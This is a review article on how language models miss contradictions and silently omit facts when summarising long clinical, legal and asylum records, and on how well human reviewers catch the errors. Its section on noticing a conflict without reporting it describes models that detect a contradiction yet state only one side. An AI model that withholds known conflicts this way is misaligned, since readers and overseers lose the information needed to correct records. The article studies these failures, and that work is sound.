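*Towards Error-Free EHRs* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides a test on real charts, using 105 notes from MIMIC-III, a public database of hospital records. Eight trained annotators checked 8,042 items in the notes, such as drugs and measurements, against 14 tables of structured data, and consulted physicians on difficult cases. The team's earlier test, *EHRCon* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2024), covered 4,101 items and mostly involved checking whether a value or event in a note also appeared in a table. The new one includes statements that need interpretation, such as a claim that a patient improved, which has to be checked against a series of measurements.

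The annotators marked 27% of the items inconsistent. The share was 42% in discharge summaries and about 16% in physicians' and nurses' notes. The label covers statements that the tables fail to support as well as statements they contradict, so these figures aren't rates of contradiction.

The team's own system extracts the items from each note and looks up matching records with software tools. Gemini 2.5 Flash, released in 2025, did best of the four models they tried. Under the more lenient scoring, its recall was 73% to 80%, depending on the type of note, and its precision was about 72%. These figures count every item the system classified correctly, including the consistent ones, so they don't show what share of the inconsistencies it caught. A system that extracted every item perfectly and labeled them all consistent would score about 73% on both measures.

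Kwon and colleagues sorted 100 errors from each of four models by type. For all four, the most common error was a premature conclusion, in which the model stopped searching the tables before it had enough evidence. Removing the tools that match a note's wording to table entries slightly improved the results, so better lookup tools were not a simple remedy.

The system also skips anything it dates to before the current hospital stay, because the tables usually cover only that stay. This avoids false alarms about old events, but a note's claim about a 2019 allergy would probably go unchecked.

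### Search or reasoning

Very short inputs can test reasoning with almost no search. In *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025) gave models a self-contradictory list of distances and directions between objects on an imaginary map. The models had to state where one object lay relative to another or reply that the information was inconsistent. GPT-4o reported the inconsistency in 15.0% of 380 trials, DeepSeek-R1 in 58.4%, o1-mini in 91.3% and o4-mini in 98.9%.

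All of these models were given the whole list, so the differences come from reasoning. On a similar map without contradictions, GPT-4o got most of the positions wrong, while o4-mini got almost none wrong. A model that can't work out where the objects are is unlikely to notice that the list contradicts itself.

The result has two weaknesses. Lin and colleagues report no trials in which the list was consistent and the models could reply "inconsistent", so a model that always replied "inconsistent" would have scored 100%. Also, 20 objects form exactly 380 ordered pairs, which suggests that the trials may have been 380 different questions about one contradictory map.

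*Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports* (November 2026) did include consistent cases. It describes RAD-LINTER, a language model trained to compare X-ray reports with evidence from the image. Given that evidence, RAD-LINTER flagged 97.7% of 262 inconsistent items and wrongly flagged 0.6% of 262 consistent ones.

In August 2026, *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* reported on 15 models that read pairs of clinical notes, identical except for one sentence that was wrong in one of them. The models could locate the relevant evidence but could not judge it, so supplying the evidence isn't always enough. Some tended to report an error in one language and no error in another. This task is harder than noticing that two dates differ, because spotting a clinical error can take medical knowledge as well as a comparison of statements.

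For the strongest models, finding conflicting statements in a long record is probably a larger obstacle than judging them, at least when the conflict is plainly factual. If a search finds only 70% of the conflicting pairs, a model that judges 98% of those correctly still misses about three in ten of all the conflicts. The premature conclusions in Kwon and colleagues' study fit this view, as does GPT-4o's tendency to stop after one contradiction. Conflicts that depend on clinical or legal judgement are likely to remain hard even when both statements are side by side.

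There is little evidence on how well models from late 2026 catch contradictions. The tests on whole documents, on Wikipedia and on hospital notes all used models from 2025 or earlier. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect scores on long conversations don't show whether it can find contradictions, because a model searching for contradictions isn't told which item to look for.

### Noticing a conflict and not reporting it

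A model may also detect a conflict but report only one side, which can look exactly like missing the conflict. One model might write that the patient is allergic to penicillin because it never connected the 2024 note with the clinic letter. Another might connect them, favor the newer document and write the same sentence. Omitting the conflict can cause trouble even when the model chooses correctly, because if it answers "not allergic" without mentioning the 2024 note, nobody learns that the note needs correcting.

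A follow-up question helps to tell whether a model missed a contradiction or noticed it and didn't mention it. If the model can quote both statements when asked whether the documents disagree, it was able to find the conflict, although the question may have prompted a new comparison. Its written reasoning, where available, is better evidence, because reasoning that discusses both documents before a one-sided answer shows that the model noticed. Gemini 3.1 Pro often went along with an outdated fact in a question even though it could recognise the change when asked directly, which suggests that models commonly notice conflicts without mentioning them.

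*ConflictScore* (2026) measures the result of both failures, a confident claim on a point where the sources disagree. It counts a claim as conflicting if at least one source document supports it and at least one contradicts it. Some of the test material comes from debatable questions, such as whether infinite scrolling is good web design, on which sources can differ in opinion without either being wrong. A hospital using such a score would want to separate such differences of opinion from errors in the chart.

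Unresolved conflicts can also make a model's answers worse. In *Contradictions in Context*, Javadi, Mirabi and colleagues (2025) had models answer questions about medicines using medical research abstracts. When very similar abstracts contradicted each other, the answers became less accurate and less consistent.

One simple safeguard is to require every answer to include a separate field for statements in the record that contradict it, each with a quotation and a date. When sources conflict, the model must then either list the opposing statements or leave the field empty. An empty field still needs checking, because the record may be consistent or the model may never have compared the relevant documents.

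## Silent omission

Silent omission means leaving out something the task required without telling the reader. A model can do this by reporting only one side of a contradiction. Every summary leaves out most of its source, so whether an omission is a failure depends on the task. A summary of the penicillin file for an anaesthetist choosing an antibiotic fails if it omits the 2022 allergy test, because the choice depends on the result. A summary for a physiotherapist planning knee exercises can leave the test out.

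Some requirements are explicit, such as when someone asks for every court order in a file. Others come from professional rules about what a document must contain, or from the document's obvious purpose. Reviewers have more room to disagree about whether an item belonged in the summary when the requirement is less explicit.

Several other failures look similar. The table shows four possible responses to the request "List every statement about penicillin in this chart".

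| Response | Type of failure |
|---|---|
| The 2019 and 2024 entries, presented as the full list | Silent omission |
| The same two entries, with a note that the model could not read the clinic letters | Declared omission |
| All three statements, plus a 2021 reaction that no document mentions | Invention |
| All three statements, but no remark that the laboratory report cited in the 2022 letter is not in the chart | Overlooked gap in the record |

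After a declared omission, the reader knows to open the clinic letters. A standard warning that "this summary may be incomplete" doesn't show the reader where to look, and it appears on complete summaries too. Silent omissions are harder to catch than invented reactions because they leave no sentence to check against the chart. In the last row, the model has reported everything in the chart, so a reader can notice the gap only by knowing what the chart should contain. Software that withholds part of a record can also produce the incomplete list in the first row, but that is a coverage failure.

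The definition is hardest to apply when an item becomes important only later. For example, a 2021 note might mention that a patient worked two summers in a shipyard. In 2024, a model summarises the chart for a clinic treating the patient's broken wrist and leaves out the job. Two years later, the patient develops a lung disease that asbestos can cause, and the shipyard work becomes one of the most important facts in the chart.

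The 2024 summary still contains no silent omission, because a competent doctor with the same chart and task would also have left out the job. If omissions were judged in hindsight, almost any of them could count as a failure, and only a full copy of the chart would be safe.

If the summary replaces the record, as when a model reads a chart in chunks and carries forward only its own summary, it must also keep what later readers are likely to need. Doctors routinely ask about a patient's past jobs, so dropping them would be a silent omission even though nobody could have predicted the disease that made them relevant. An organisation can avoid much of this problem by keeping the original documents and making a new summary for each new purpose.

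### Lawsuit summaries

*GAVEL*, the January 2026 test on civil rights lawsuits, comes close to explicitly requiring models to include specific facts. Dou and colleagues put the definitions of all 26 checklist items in each model's instructions, so a model that left out a settlement was omitting an item defined in its instructions. The test has 100 cases, 20 at each of five lengths from about 32,000 to 512,000 tokens. All 12 models tested came out in 2025.

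A language model scores a summary by extracting the values for each checklist item from it and from a legal expert's summary of the same case, then comparing the two sets. If an item has a single value, such as the filing date, a match earns one point and a partial match, where one value contains the other, earns half a point. If an item has several values, such as the remedies sought, the model matches them one by one.

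Suppose the expert's summary contains six values: a filing date, three remedies and two settlement terms. The model's summary contains the right date, two of those remedies and one remedy the expert didn't mention. Three of its four values match, so precision is 75%. It has three of the expert's six values, so recall is 50%. The final score pools the values from all 26 items, so items with many values count for more, and a summary can score well even if it omits the only settlement term in the case.

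Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model overall, had a recall of 55.3%, so it missed about 45% of what the experts included. For ten of the 12 models, precision was at least ten points higher than recall. Dou and colleagues conclude that omission is a bigger problem than invention. The recall figures show a lot of omission, but low precision doesn't necessarily mean invention, because a true fact also lowers precision if the expert chose to leave it out.

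The losses were very uneven. The table shows, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well the top five models' summaries matched the experts' on eight groups of items. The last column shows how much recall rose when models instead worked through each case in chunks and filled in the checklist as they went.

| Type of information | Match in ordinary summaries | Recall gain from chunks (points) |
|---|---|---|
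| Basic case information | above 0.6 | 13.9 |
| Judge | above 0.6 | 20.1 |
| Legal foundation | above 0.6 | 25.3 |
| Decrees | 0.4 to 0.5 | 30.4 |
| Factual background | 0.4 to 0.5 | 34.6 |
| Monitoring of a settlement or order | below 0.2 | 20.9 |
| Settlements | below 0.2 | 36.6 |
| Related cases | below 0.2 | 45.9 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.97 on filing dates, but 0.12, 0.11 and 0.00 on the three kinds of settlement detail. Its settlement details were missing or incomplete in every case where the expert gave them. Only eight of the 100 cases had settlement terms, so these figures rest on few examples. A settlement tends to appear once, near the end of the file, while the parties' names recur throughout. Someone using a summary to learn how a case ended would miss the terms far more often than they would expect from the average recall.

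Across all nine groups, including court filings, working in chunks raised recall by an average of 28.2 percentage points. Dou and colleagues describe this as a relative gain of 60%, which implies a rise from about 47% to about 75%. Some of the gain probably comes from changing the task from writing a summary to filling in a checklist. A summary has to be short and readable, while a checklist can hold any number of values, and the models filled in each item separately.

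The checklists also contained many values that didn't match. The best chunk-by-chunk method reached an F1 of only 38.8. If its recall was about 75%, its precision would have been about 26%, although the F1 and recall figures may not cover the same cases. At that precision, a lawyer would have to sort through roughly four entries to find one that an expert would have included. That may be acceptable for a search that mustn't miss a settlement.

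Some models received only part of the longer cases. When a case exceeded a model's context window, the researchers cut text from the end of every document in proportion to its length. Gemma 3 27B, with a window of 128,000 tokens, received at most about a quarter of the longest cases, and its checklist score fell from 53.8 on the shortest cases to 34.1 on the longest. GPT-4.1's score also fell, from 57.9 to 47.3, but missing text can't explain the drop because every case fit in its window. The longest cases were different lawsuits from the shortest and may have been harder to summarise. GPT-5's score rose slightly, from 52.6 to 55.4, even though its window was too small for most of the longest cases.

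Short summaries are another likely cause of omissions. On the two longest groups of cases, the experts wrote about 1,200 words on average, while the commercial models other than GPT-5 typically wrote 500 to 800. Asking the models for 1,200 words would be an easy way to find out how much of what they omit is due to length alone.

The extraction step makes mistakes too. When its extractions were compared with those people made from the same summaries, GPT-5 scored 72.2 out of 100, and the best open model scored 69.2. If the extractor overlooks a settlement term in a model's summary, the score wrongly counts it as omitted, so the models' true recall could be higher than reported.

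In 78% of their summaries, the experts included facts that weren't on the checklist, such as whether the case had closed. They added 6.8 of these facts on average. The models' summaries rarely contained them. GPT-4.1 scored highest on these facts, with 17.3 out of 100, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 7.3. Few of these gaps clearly count as silent omissions, because the instructions didn't name the facts and two experts might have chosen different ones.

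### Noticing that something is missing

A model can't report an omission it hasn't detected. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) is a very simple test of this ability. Models received a document and a copy with about one line in ten removed, and were asked which lines were missing. The documents were poems, number sequences and changes to computer code. The original and the copy together averaged only 5,000 tokens. The table gives F1 scores for some of the 14 models tested, several of which reasoned in writing before answering.

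| Model | Average | Code | Poems | Numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 71.2 | 30.9 | 87.3 | 95.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 69.6 | 40.0 | 72.7 | 96.0 |
| o3-mini | 60.7 | 38.9 | 65.0 | 78.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.3 | 36.2 | 54.3 | 57.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 40.2 | 29.0 | 32.8 | 58.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 30.4 | 23.1 | 38.7 | 29.5 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 14.7 | 17.3 | 4.9 | 21.9 |

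A simple program that compares the two versions line by line would get everything right. The models were much better at spotting additions than omissions. When Fu and colleagues inserted lines instead of removing them, the three models they tried scored about 99% on poems and at least 86% on code. This comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because the inserted lines came from *Harry Potter* and stand out in code even to a reader who has never seen the original.

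Models were worse at identifying missing lines when fewer were missing. Fu and colleagues suggest that a model can keep reciting the original through a long gap until it reaches a line that is still there, whereas scattered single gaps keep interrupting it. A single page missing from a long file might be hard to notice for the same reason.

The proposed explanation is that a model can attend only to tokens that are present. A deleted line leaves no tokens in the copy, so the attention weight goes to the remaining text.

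To test this, the researchers inserted "<missing line>" wherever they had removed something. Average scores rose from 66.9 to 83.3 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet without reasoning, from 35.5 to 52.1 for GPT-4.1-mini, and from 40.2 to 62.1 for Llama 4 Maverick. The result fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the markers also show how many lines are missing and where, which would help a person just as much.

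Written reasoning partly helps with this problem because a model can copy out the original and compare as it goes. Across Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it improved scores by 7.9% and added about 8,000 tokens on average, more than the length of the input. The models tested date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, and newer models with stronger reasoning could score much higher. Even a perfect score would prove little about summaries, because a summary rewords its source and has no lines to match.

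### Using a second model to find omissions

Many companies use LLM judges to check AI-written text. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such judges can find omissions in clinical notes that AI scribes write from recorded consultations. Fox works for Composo, which runs LLM judges commercially and so has an interest in the subject.

The team built 500 pairs of notes, each with a complete note and a copy containing a single error. In 298 pairs, they removed a fact that the consultation established, and in the other 202 they added or changed one. They then tried eight versions of a judge, all running on the same GPT-family model with reasoning switched off.

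The judges were good at recognising added or changed facts, scoring the flawed note below its complete twin in 79% to 94% of pairs, counting each tie as half. For omissions the range was 50% to 63%, where guessing would give 50%. The results were worse when a judge had only one note to assess, as it would in practice. Two versions flagged 40% to 42% of the notes with omissions, but also 32% of the complete ones. Rewording the question and taking several votes didn't produce a usable detector. A Gemini-family model did somewhat better, flagging about 20% of notes with omissions and at most 4% of complete notes.

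A judge asked only whether anything is missing from a note has nothing specific to look for. Fox and colleagues therefore had models first list the facts established in the consultation and then check the note for each one.

| Method | Notes with omissions flagged (%) | Complete notes flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Best scoring judge, asked about the whole note | 8.3 | 6.5 |
| Separate check of each fact | 24.6 | 2.7 |
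| One prompt that lists and checks the facts | 36.9 | 6.2 |

The improvement is large, but even the best method missed almost two-thirds of the notes with omissions. It did worst when another part of the note still referred to the missing fact. For example, an abnormal finding might be missing from "examination" but still appear in the doctor's conclusion. A judge that checks whether the note mentions the finding will count it as present. In the complete notes, 32% of the facts appeared in more than one place.

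The same approach should be harder to use on an institutional record. A consultation produces a few dozen important facts, while a hospital chart can contain thousands, most of which a summary should leave out. The judge would have to identify the facts the task required before checking for them, and it could miss the same rare items as the model that wrote the summary.

### Omission rates in clinical summaries

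Models leave out relevant facts even when the source is short. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo write a discharge summary from the doctor's note for each of 100 visits to a San Francisco emergency department. A typical note was about 800 words, short enough for the models to receive in full. Two emergency doctors in training reviewed each summary, and a senior doctor settled any disagreements.

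| Summaries with at least one | GPT-4 (%) | GPT-3.5-turbo (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Omission of relevant information | 47 | 50 |
| Invented information | 42 | 64 |
| Inaccuracy | 10 | 36 |

GPT-4 made far fewer inaccurate statements than the older model but left out relevant information almost as often. Its summaries were shorter, with a median of 235 words compared with the older model's 370, which may have cancelled out some of its advantage. The omissions included a heart murmur, a cut on the patient's left side, a concern about a Tylenol overdose and, in one case, every imaging result. Many of the invented details were a product of the test itself, because GPT-4 often filled in words that the hospital had removed to protect patients' privacy.

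Most of the omissions looked minor. A senior doctor rated the potential harm of each error from 0 to 7, and omissions averaged 0.67. Two scored 4, meaning possible permanent harm. One summary left out that staff had activated the emergency procedure for a stroke, and another left out a patient's eye pressure reading.

The 47% figure depends on the reviewers' judgement of what was relevant. The instructions asked for a discharge summary without listing what it should contain, so this is a looser standard than the lawsuit checklist. The reviewers agreed 91.9% of the time before they discussed their differences. That rate covers ten sections per summary, most of which had no omission, so it may overstate their agreement on the omissions.

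Judgements of importance can vary a lot without written rules. Fox and colleagues had two leading models grade the importance of the same clinical details. The models' agreement was 0.18 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. With a written guide to severity, agreement between two graders reached 0.66, although the clinical details and one of the models were also different. Two hospitals could therefore report very different omission rates for the same software only because they define "relevant" differently.

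Newer products still omit important facts. Fox and colleagues cite three published audits by human reviewers in which omissions made up between 54% and 86% of all errors in AI-written notes. In their own check of 565 notes from three AI scribes already in use, they confirmed at least one failure in 31.3% of the notes. The largest group of failures involved missing or wrong allergy and medication information, and an allergy left out of the note can't reach any later summary of the chart.

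Omissions may also affect some groups more than others. Sam Rickman of the London School of Economics tested this in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (2025), using the care records of 617 older people in London. Rickman made a copy of each record with the person's gender swapped and had models summarise both versions. Summaries by Google's Gemma emphasised physical and mental health problems more when the record described a man, and played down women's needs more often. Meta's Llama 3 showed no such difference. Both models date from 2024.

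The two versions differed only in gender, so the difference in Gemma's summaries can't come from the patients' needs. It is often a difference in emphasis, so many of the summaries might individually pass a check for missing facts. But councils allocate care according to need, and a summary that describes a woman as managing well could leave out the reason she should get help. Detecting the pattern requires comparing the summaries of both versions.

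### Comparison with clinicians

The people who now write these documents also leave facts out, so a high omission rate doesn't by itself show that models are worse. *Expert-Rated Documentary Quality of AI-Assisted Hospital Discharge Reports* notes that more than 15 years of research has found conventional discharge reports are often incomplete. Fox and colleagues found the same problem when looking for an answer key for their test. They compared 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections with transcripts of the consultations, and every note differed from its transcript in at least one way that mattered. In the larger collection, 56% of the discrepancies were missing facts. The standard was strict, since a good note can leave out some of what a patient says.

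Blinded comparisons are a fairer test because the reviewers don't know who wrote which summary. In *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), 22 physicians reviewed summaries by GPT-4 Turbo and by physicians for 100 hospital stays of three to six days in San Francisco. They rated the two about equally for overall quality (3.67 out of 5 for the model and 3.77 for the physicians) but found the model's summaries less comprehensive (3.72 against 4.13).

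The model's summaries averaged 2.91 errors each, compared with 1.82 for the physicians'. Omissions accounted for most of the gap, averaging 1.75 per summary for the model and 0.86 for the physicians. They also made up five of the model's six errors that could have caused permanent harm, and all five of the physicians'.

A Dutch hospital got a similar result in April 2025 with a tool built into its record system. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* reports on 292 pairs of summaries, which eight clinicians reviewed without knowing who or what had written each one. The model's median score was 4.5 out of 5 for completeness and 5 for conciseness, while the physicians' was 5 for completeness and 4.5 for conciseness. Total scores were the same, but both reviewers of a pair trusted the physician's summary in 95.5% of cases and the model's in 85.3%.

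The model did better in other comparisons. In *Comparison of the Quality of Discharge Letters Written by Large Language Models*, GPT-4 scored higher than junior doctors on the information it provided but lower on conciseness. In this study and the Dutch one, the more complete summaries were less concise. Some differences in omission may therefore reflect how much detail each summary was meant to include, which a hospital can change for the model through its instructions.

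The largest comparison is *Clinician Acceptance of Large Language Model–Generated Discharge Summaries*, which Goldsmith, Arribas and colleagues published in *JAMA Network Open* in November 2026. According to Imperial College London's *Could AI improve discharge summaries*, the team took 1,294 real hospital stays and used a GPT-4o-mini summary for half and the clinician's original for the rest. Twelve doctors who regularly write such summaries judged them without knowing which were which. They would have signed off 92% of the model's summaries with at most minor changes, compared with 70% of the clinicians', and they rated the model's summaries as more complete.

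*AI discharge summaries outperform doctors in London trial* (Yesil, 2026) reports that missing or incorrect information earned a potential harm score of 3 or more in 26.2% of the model's summaries and 45.1% of the clinicians'. For requested actions and plans after discharge, the figures were 26.8% and 51.5%. These figures combine omissions with errors, so they don't show whether the model or the clinicians omitted more. They show that the usual human summary is a weak baseline in some hospitals, and that about a quarter of the model's summaries still carried a risk the reviewers took seriously.

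The London team used GPT-4o-mini, a small 2024 model, so a stronger model can't explain why its result differs from the one in San Francisco. The team designed its instructions with clinicians, which may have made the requirements clearer. The human summaries may also have been weaker in London, since hospitals differ in who writes summaries and how much time the writers have. The human and AI summaries in London described different patients, whereas the San Francisco reviewers compared two summaries of the same stay. This difference probably matters less, because London had about 650 summaries in each group.

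None of these comparisons shows how models perform against clinicians on very long records. The median stay in the London study was three days, and the San Francisco study excluded any stay with more than 31,000 tokens of notes. The lawsuit test includes long files, but it treats the experts' summaries as the correct answer, so it can't measure what the experts left out. Compared with clinicians, models could do better on long records, because a tired doctor may read only the latest notes, or worse, because models' recall falls as files grow.

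Doctors and a model can omit facts at the same rate but pose different risks. Different doctors tend to overlook different things, so the next doctor to see the patient may fill the gap. A hospital that uses one model on every ward could lose the same kind of fact from every summary, as Gemini 2.5 Pro did with settlement details. Average omission rates would not show this, so the hospital also needs to track omissions by type of information and patient group.

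## Whether human reviewers catch the errors

The usual safeguard against these errors is a person who checks the model's output before anyone acts on it. This check works only if the reviewer has time, has the source at hand, and can notice an error by reading the output.

Time is the most obvious limit on human review. Some emergency patients arrive with more than 200,000 words on file, which would take over 13 hours to read at 250 words a minute. A reviewer will therefore read the summary and check only what seems doubtful, missing many errors that seem plausible. The table gives four examples of such errors from imaginary chart summaries.

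| Error in the summary | What a reviewer has to do to find it |
|---|---|
| A drug dose that no patient could survive | Read the summary |
| A reaction that no document mentions | Search the record for that reaction |
| "Allergic to penicillin", copied from an old template | Look for evidence against a statement that the record appears to support |
| No mention of a kidney transplant | Read the record without knowing what to look for |

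Nothing in a summary shows what it left out, so a reviewer can discover that it omitted a patient's transplant only by reading the whole chart, which uses up the time the summary was meant to save.

Review works well for some documents. *For the record*, a 2026 review of voice technology in healthcare, cites a drop in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% when people checked notes produced by speech recognition. It also warns that omissions may be particularly hard to spot. A doctor checking a dictated note can usually compare it with their memory of the consultation, but nobody remembers the whole of a record that dozens of people wrote over ten years.

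### The Home Office's asylum summaries

The UK Home Office, which decides asylum claims, has a tool that uses a language model to summarise applicants' interview transcripts, which can run to 50 pages or more. The department's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes a pilot in two eight-week phases between May and October 2024. Caseworkers with the tool logged 334 cases, and a comparison group without it logged 95. Those with the tool reviewed transcripts 23 minutes (32%) faster on average, which implies about 49 minutes per case instead of 72.

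Technical specialists checked every summary before a caseworker saw it. They removed 9% because of inaccurate or missing information, and those cases went ahead without a summary. The pilot therefore can't show how many of the faults in those summaries caseworkers would have caught. The true share of faulty summaries could be higher, because the specialists may have missed some. The evaluation doesn't separate inaccuracies from omissions or report how long the specialists' checks took.

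The department also reports that 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries. Only 26 people returned the survey it used, so 23% would be six people. About 42%, or 11 people, felt the summaries gave the right amount of information.

The Home Office checked a sample of decisions from each group. Similar shares passed, and none of the problems had a reported link to the tool. This is mildly reassuring, but the evaluation doesn't report the sample size or whether the checkers reread the transcripts. They would have needed to reread them to notice a fact missing from both the summary and the decision.

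The department looked for over-reliance by interviewing caseworkers, and none felt the summaries had influenced their decisions. Interviews are a poor way to detect automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output without checking it enough, because people who overlook an error don't know they overlooked it.

How likely the caseworkers were to catch errors depends on how they saved the 23 minutes. The Home Office designed the tool partly to help caseworkers refamiliarise themselves with a case. A caseworker who reads the whole transcript once and later uses the summary as a reminder can still notice an omission, but one who reads the summary first and then skims the transcript probably can't. The evaluation doesn't report how much of each transcript the caseworkers read.

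In March 2026, the barristers Robin Allen, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson examined the tool in *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government*, a legal opinion commissioned by the digital rights organisation Open Rights Group. Caseworkers must consider every material fact, and the barristers argue that summaries "may 'filter out' crucial information". If a caseworker relied on such a summary instead of the transcript, the decision could be unlawful even though a person made it. The barristers found no clear guidance telling caseworkers to consider all the original material, and no way to trace a statement in a summary back to the transcript.

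Most of these conclusions describe risks that depend on how caseworkers use the tool. The barristers are firmer about disclosure. Applicants apparently don't know that the Home Office uses AI on their claims and never see the summaries, and the barristers think this is likely to be unlawful. The opinion is advice to a campaign group and doesn't bind the Home Office or the courts.

Disclosing the AI summaries to asylum applicants would also help to catch errors. EIN's *Legal opinion argues Home Office’s use of AI in determining asylum claims* quotes the barristers as saying that an applicant is "well-placed to correct" the information in a summary. Applicants know what they said in the interview, so they can notice an omission by reading the summary alone, which hardly any other reviewer could do.

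The government answered questions about the tool in Parliament the following month. In *Asylum*, an answer about error rates dated 20 April, the Home Office minister Alex Norris (2026) gave the pilot's figures of 9% and 23%. Asked how the department would keep incomplete or inaccurate summaries from reaching caseworkers, Norris replied on 28 April that the tool can't decide a claim and that caseworkers must read all the evidence before deciding one. He added that routine quality checks cover whether the caseworker considered every document.

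That reply states the duty on which the barristers could find no clear guidance, but it doesn't mention specialists screening each summary, as they did in the pilot. The tool went into use on 27 April, while the department was still setting out its arrangements for evaluation and feedback. At the pilot's error rate, 90 of every 1,000 unscreened summaries would reach caseworkers with a known type of fault, and if caseworkers caught half of those, 45 would go unnoticed.

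Open Rights Group's June briefing, *AI in Asylum Decisions* (2026), reports that the tool uses GPT-4o, a model from 2024. It also reports that the Home Office has confirmed it did not follow the principles in the government's own AI Playbook, and referred to the pilots when explaining why. The Playbook came out in February 2025, after the pilots but more than a year before the full rollout.

### Fewer edits and more errors at NYU Langone

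*Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025) tested review under time pressure, using 100 hospital stays of four to eight days at NYU Langone Health in New York in December 2023. Each stay had two summaries, one written by the clinicians who treated the patient and one by an Epic tool running on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Ten resident physicians edited both without being told which was which. The residents had ten minutes to read the patient's record and three minutes to improve each summary. Eight senior physicians then compared the edited versions and gave 200 ratings.

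The researchers measured editing by counting the fewest character changes needed to turn the original into the edited version and dividing by the length of the longer text. By this measure, the residents changed 31.5% of the text in the AI accounts and 44.8% in the clinicians' accounts. The senior physicians rated the edited AI accounts as more complete. But they judged that the clinicians' version had fewer false statements in 52 ratings and the AI version in 19, with no difference in the other 129. In 43 of the 52, they rated the clinicians' version only slightly better, so most of the extra errors were probably minor.

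Small and colleagues call this the first evidence that AI drafts may lead rushed clinicians to make more documentation errors than they do now. Small, the lead author, blames automation bias, saying in *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'* (Becker's Hospital Review) that AI "can convince clinicians" its text is correct. The study can't confirm this explanation because the researchers didn't count the errors in the drafts before editing. The AI accounts may have contained more errors to begin with, and the residents may have been equally good at finding errors in both kinds of account.

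Subramanian and Rosner (2025), in *Advancing Toward Clinical Deployment of AI-Generated Discharge Summaries*, point out that ten minutes with an unfamiliar patient's record may not have been enough for the residents to detect subtle errors. A doctor who had treated the patient all week would have an advantage. The models' small context windows also forced the tool to write summaries of summaries, which often put events in the wrong order. Models with longer windows don't need this step.

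### Errors that doctors leave in

*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) reports a trial from October 2026 that counted errors before and after review. Researchers randomly assigned 153 children leaving a paediatric emergency department to documents that staff assembled from templates or to drafts by an open model running on the hospital's own computers. The analysis covered 117 children, 58 of them with AI drafts.

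| Type of error in the AI drafts | Errors | Removed or corrected by doctors | Left in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement the record did not support | 22 | 18 | 4 |
| Abbreviation expanded wrongly | 22 | 6 | 16 |

The doctors caught 82% of the unsupported statements but only 27% of the wrongly expanded abbreviations. With 22 errors of each type, these rates are imprecise, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance. An unsupported statement adds something the doctor doesn't remember, while a wrong expansion appears where the doctor expects to read something similar. For instance, "MS" can stand for multiple sclerosis or mitral stenosis, a heart valve disease, and either phrase looks natural in a list of past illnesses.

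The researchers rated none of the discrepancies in the 117 final records as seriously consequential, so the errors the doctors missed appear to have done little harm in this trial. The figures in Yesil's account don't cover omissions.

The doctors had edited 48 of the 58 drafts, so a hospital that counted edits would have concluded that they were reviewing carefully. But much editing has nothing to do with errors. In interviews for *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, clinicians described replacing informal wording and shortening text so that a note would "look professional". *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* found that clinicians made many corrections to names, doses and test details, but also turned paragraphs into lists and moved passages to other headings.

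Editing can even remove useful information. In a South Korean study described in the journal JUCM, six emergency physicians worked on 50 patient cases. Reviewers rated the unedited AI drafts 4.34 out of 5 for completeness, the edited versions 4.23, and notes written by hand 4.03. The physicians may have cut details they considered unnecessary. With the AI drafts, median writing time fell from 69.5 to 32 seconds, which leaves little time to check anything against a record.

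### Where review improves the result

Doctors' review improved AI drafts in a small trial at Kyoto University Hospital. In *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation* (Takayama, Sado and colleagues, 2026), 17 doctors wrote discharge summaries and referral letters for six fictional eye patients. Eight edited drafts by Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, a small model, and nine wrote everything themselves. Specialists who didn't know how each document was produced rated the edited drafts above the doctors' own documents on most measures of quality. The unedited drafts scored lowest.

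The reviewers worked under favorable conditions. Doctors without the tool needed only about seven minutes per summary, so the records must have been short enough to read in full, and the hospital's eye department had helped develop the tool. Editing a draft took about as long as writing a summary from scratch. On short records, then, a doctor can improve a draft by checking it properly, but may save no time.

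Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* describes a 2025 pilot with real patients, in which 11 physicians on a 24-bed unit received summaries drafted overnight by email each morning and could use or ignore them. The physicians found inaccuracies in 20% of the 100 drafts they gave feedback on and omissions in 25%. They judged that, if left unedited, 88 drafts had no potential for harm, 21 could cause mild harm and one could cause moderate harm.

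The most serious case was an omission. The draft reported that a patient had moved from intravenous to oral antibiotics, but not that the nine-day course of treatment was already complete. The oral antibiotics were given to prevent infection because of an unrelated condition. The physician noticed the omission, although independent reviewers later judged that the draft posed no risk. Doctors can therefore catch omissions when they know the patient. The pilot doesn't show how many they missed, because its error figures come from the same physicians' feedback.

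April Liang, a Stanford physician who worked on the study, found the drafts most useful for patients with long stays whom she had met shortly before discharge. One draft alerted her to a patient's anaemia, which the patient's regular doctor needed to know about. The drafts can fill gaps in a doctor's knowledge, but a doctor who has just met the patient is also less able to notice what the draft leaves out.

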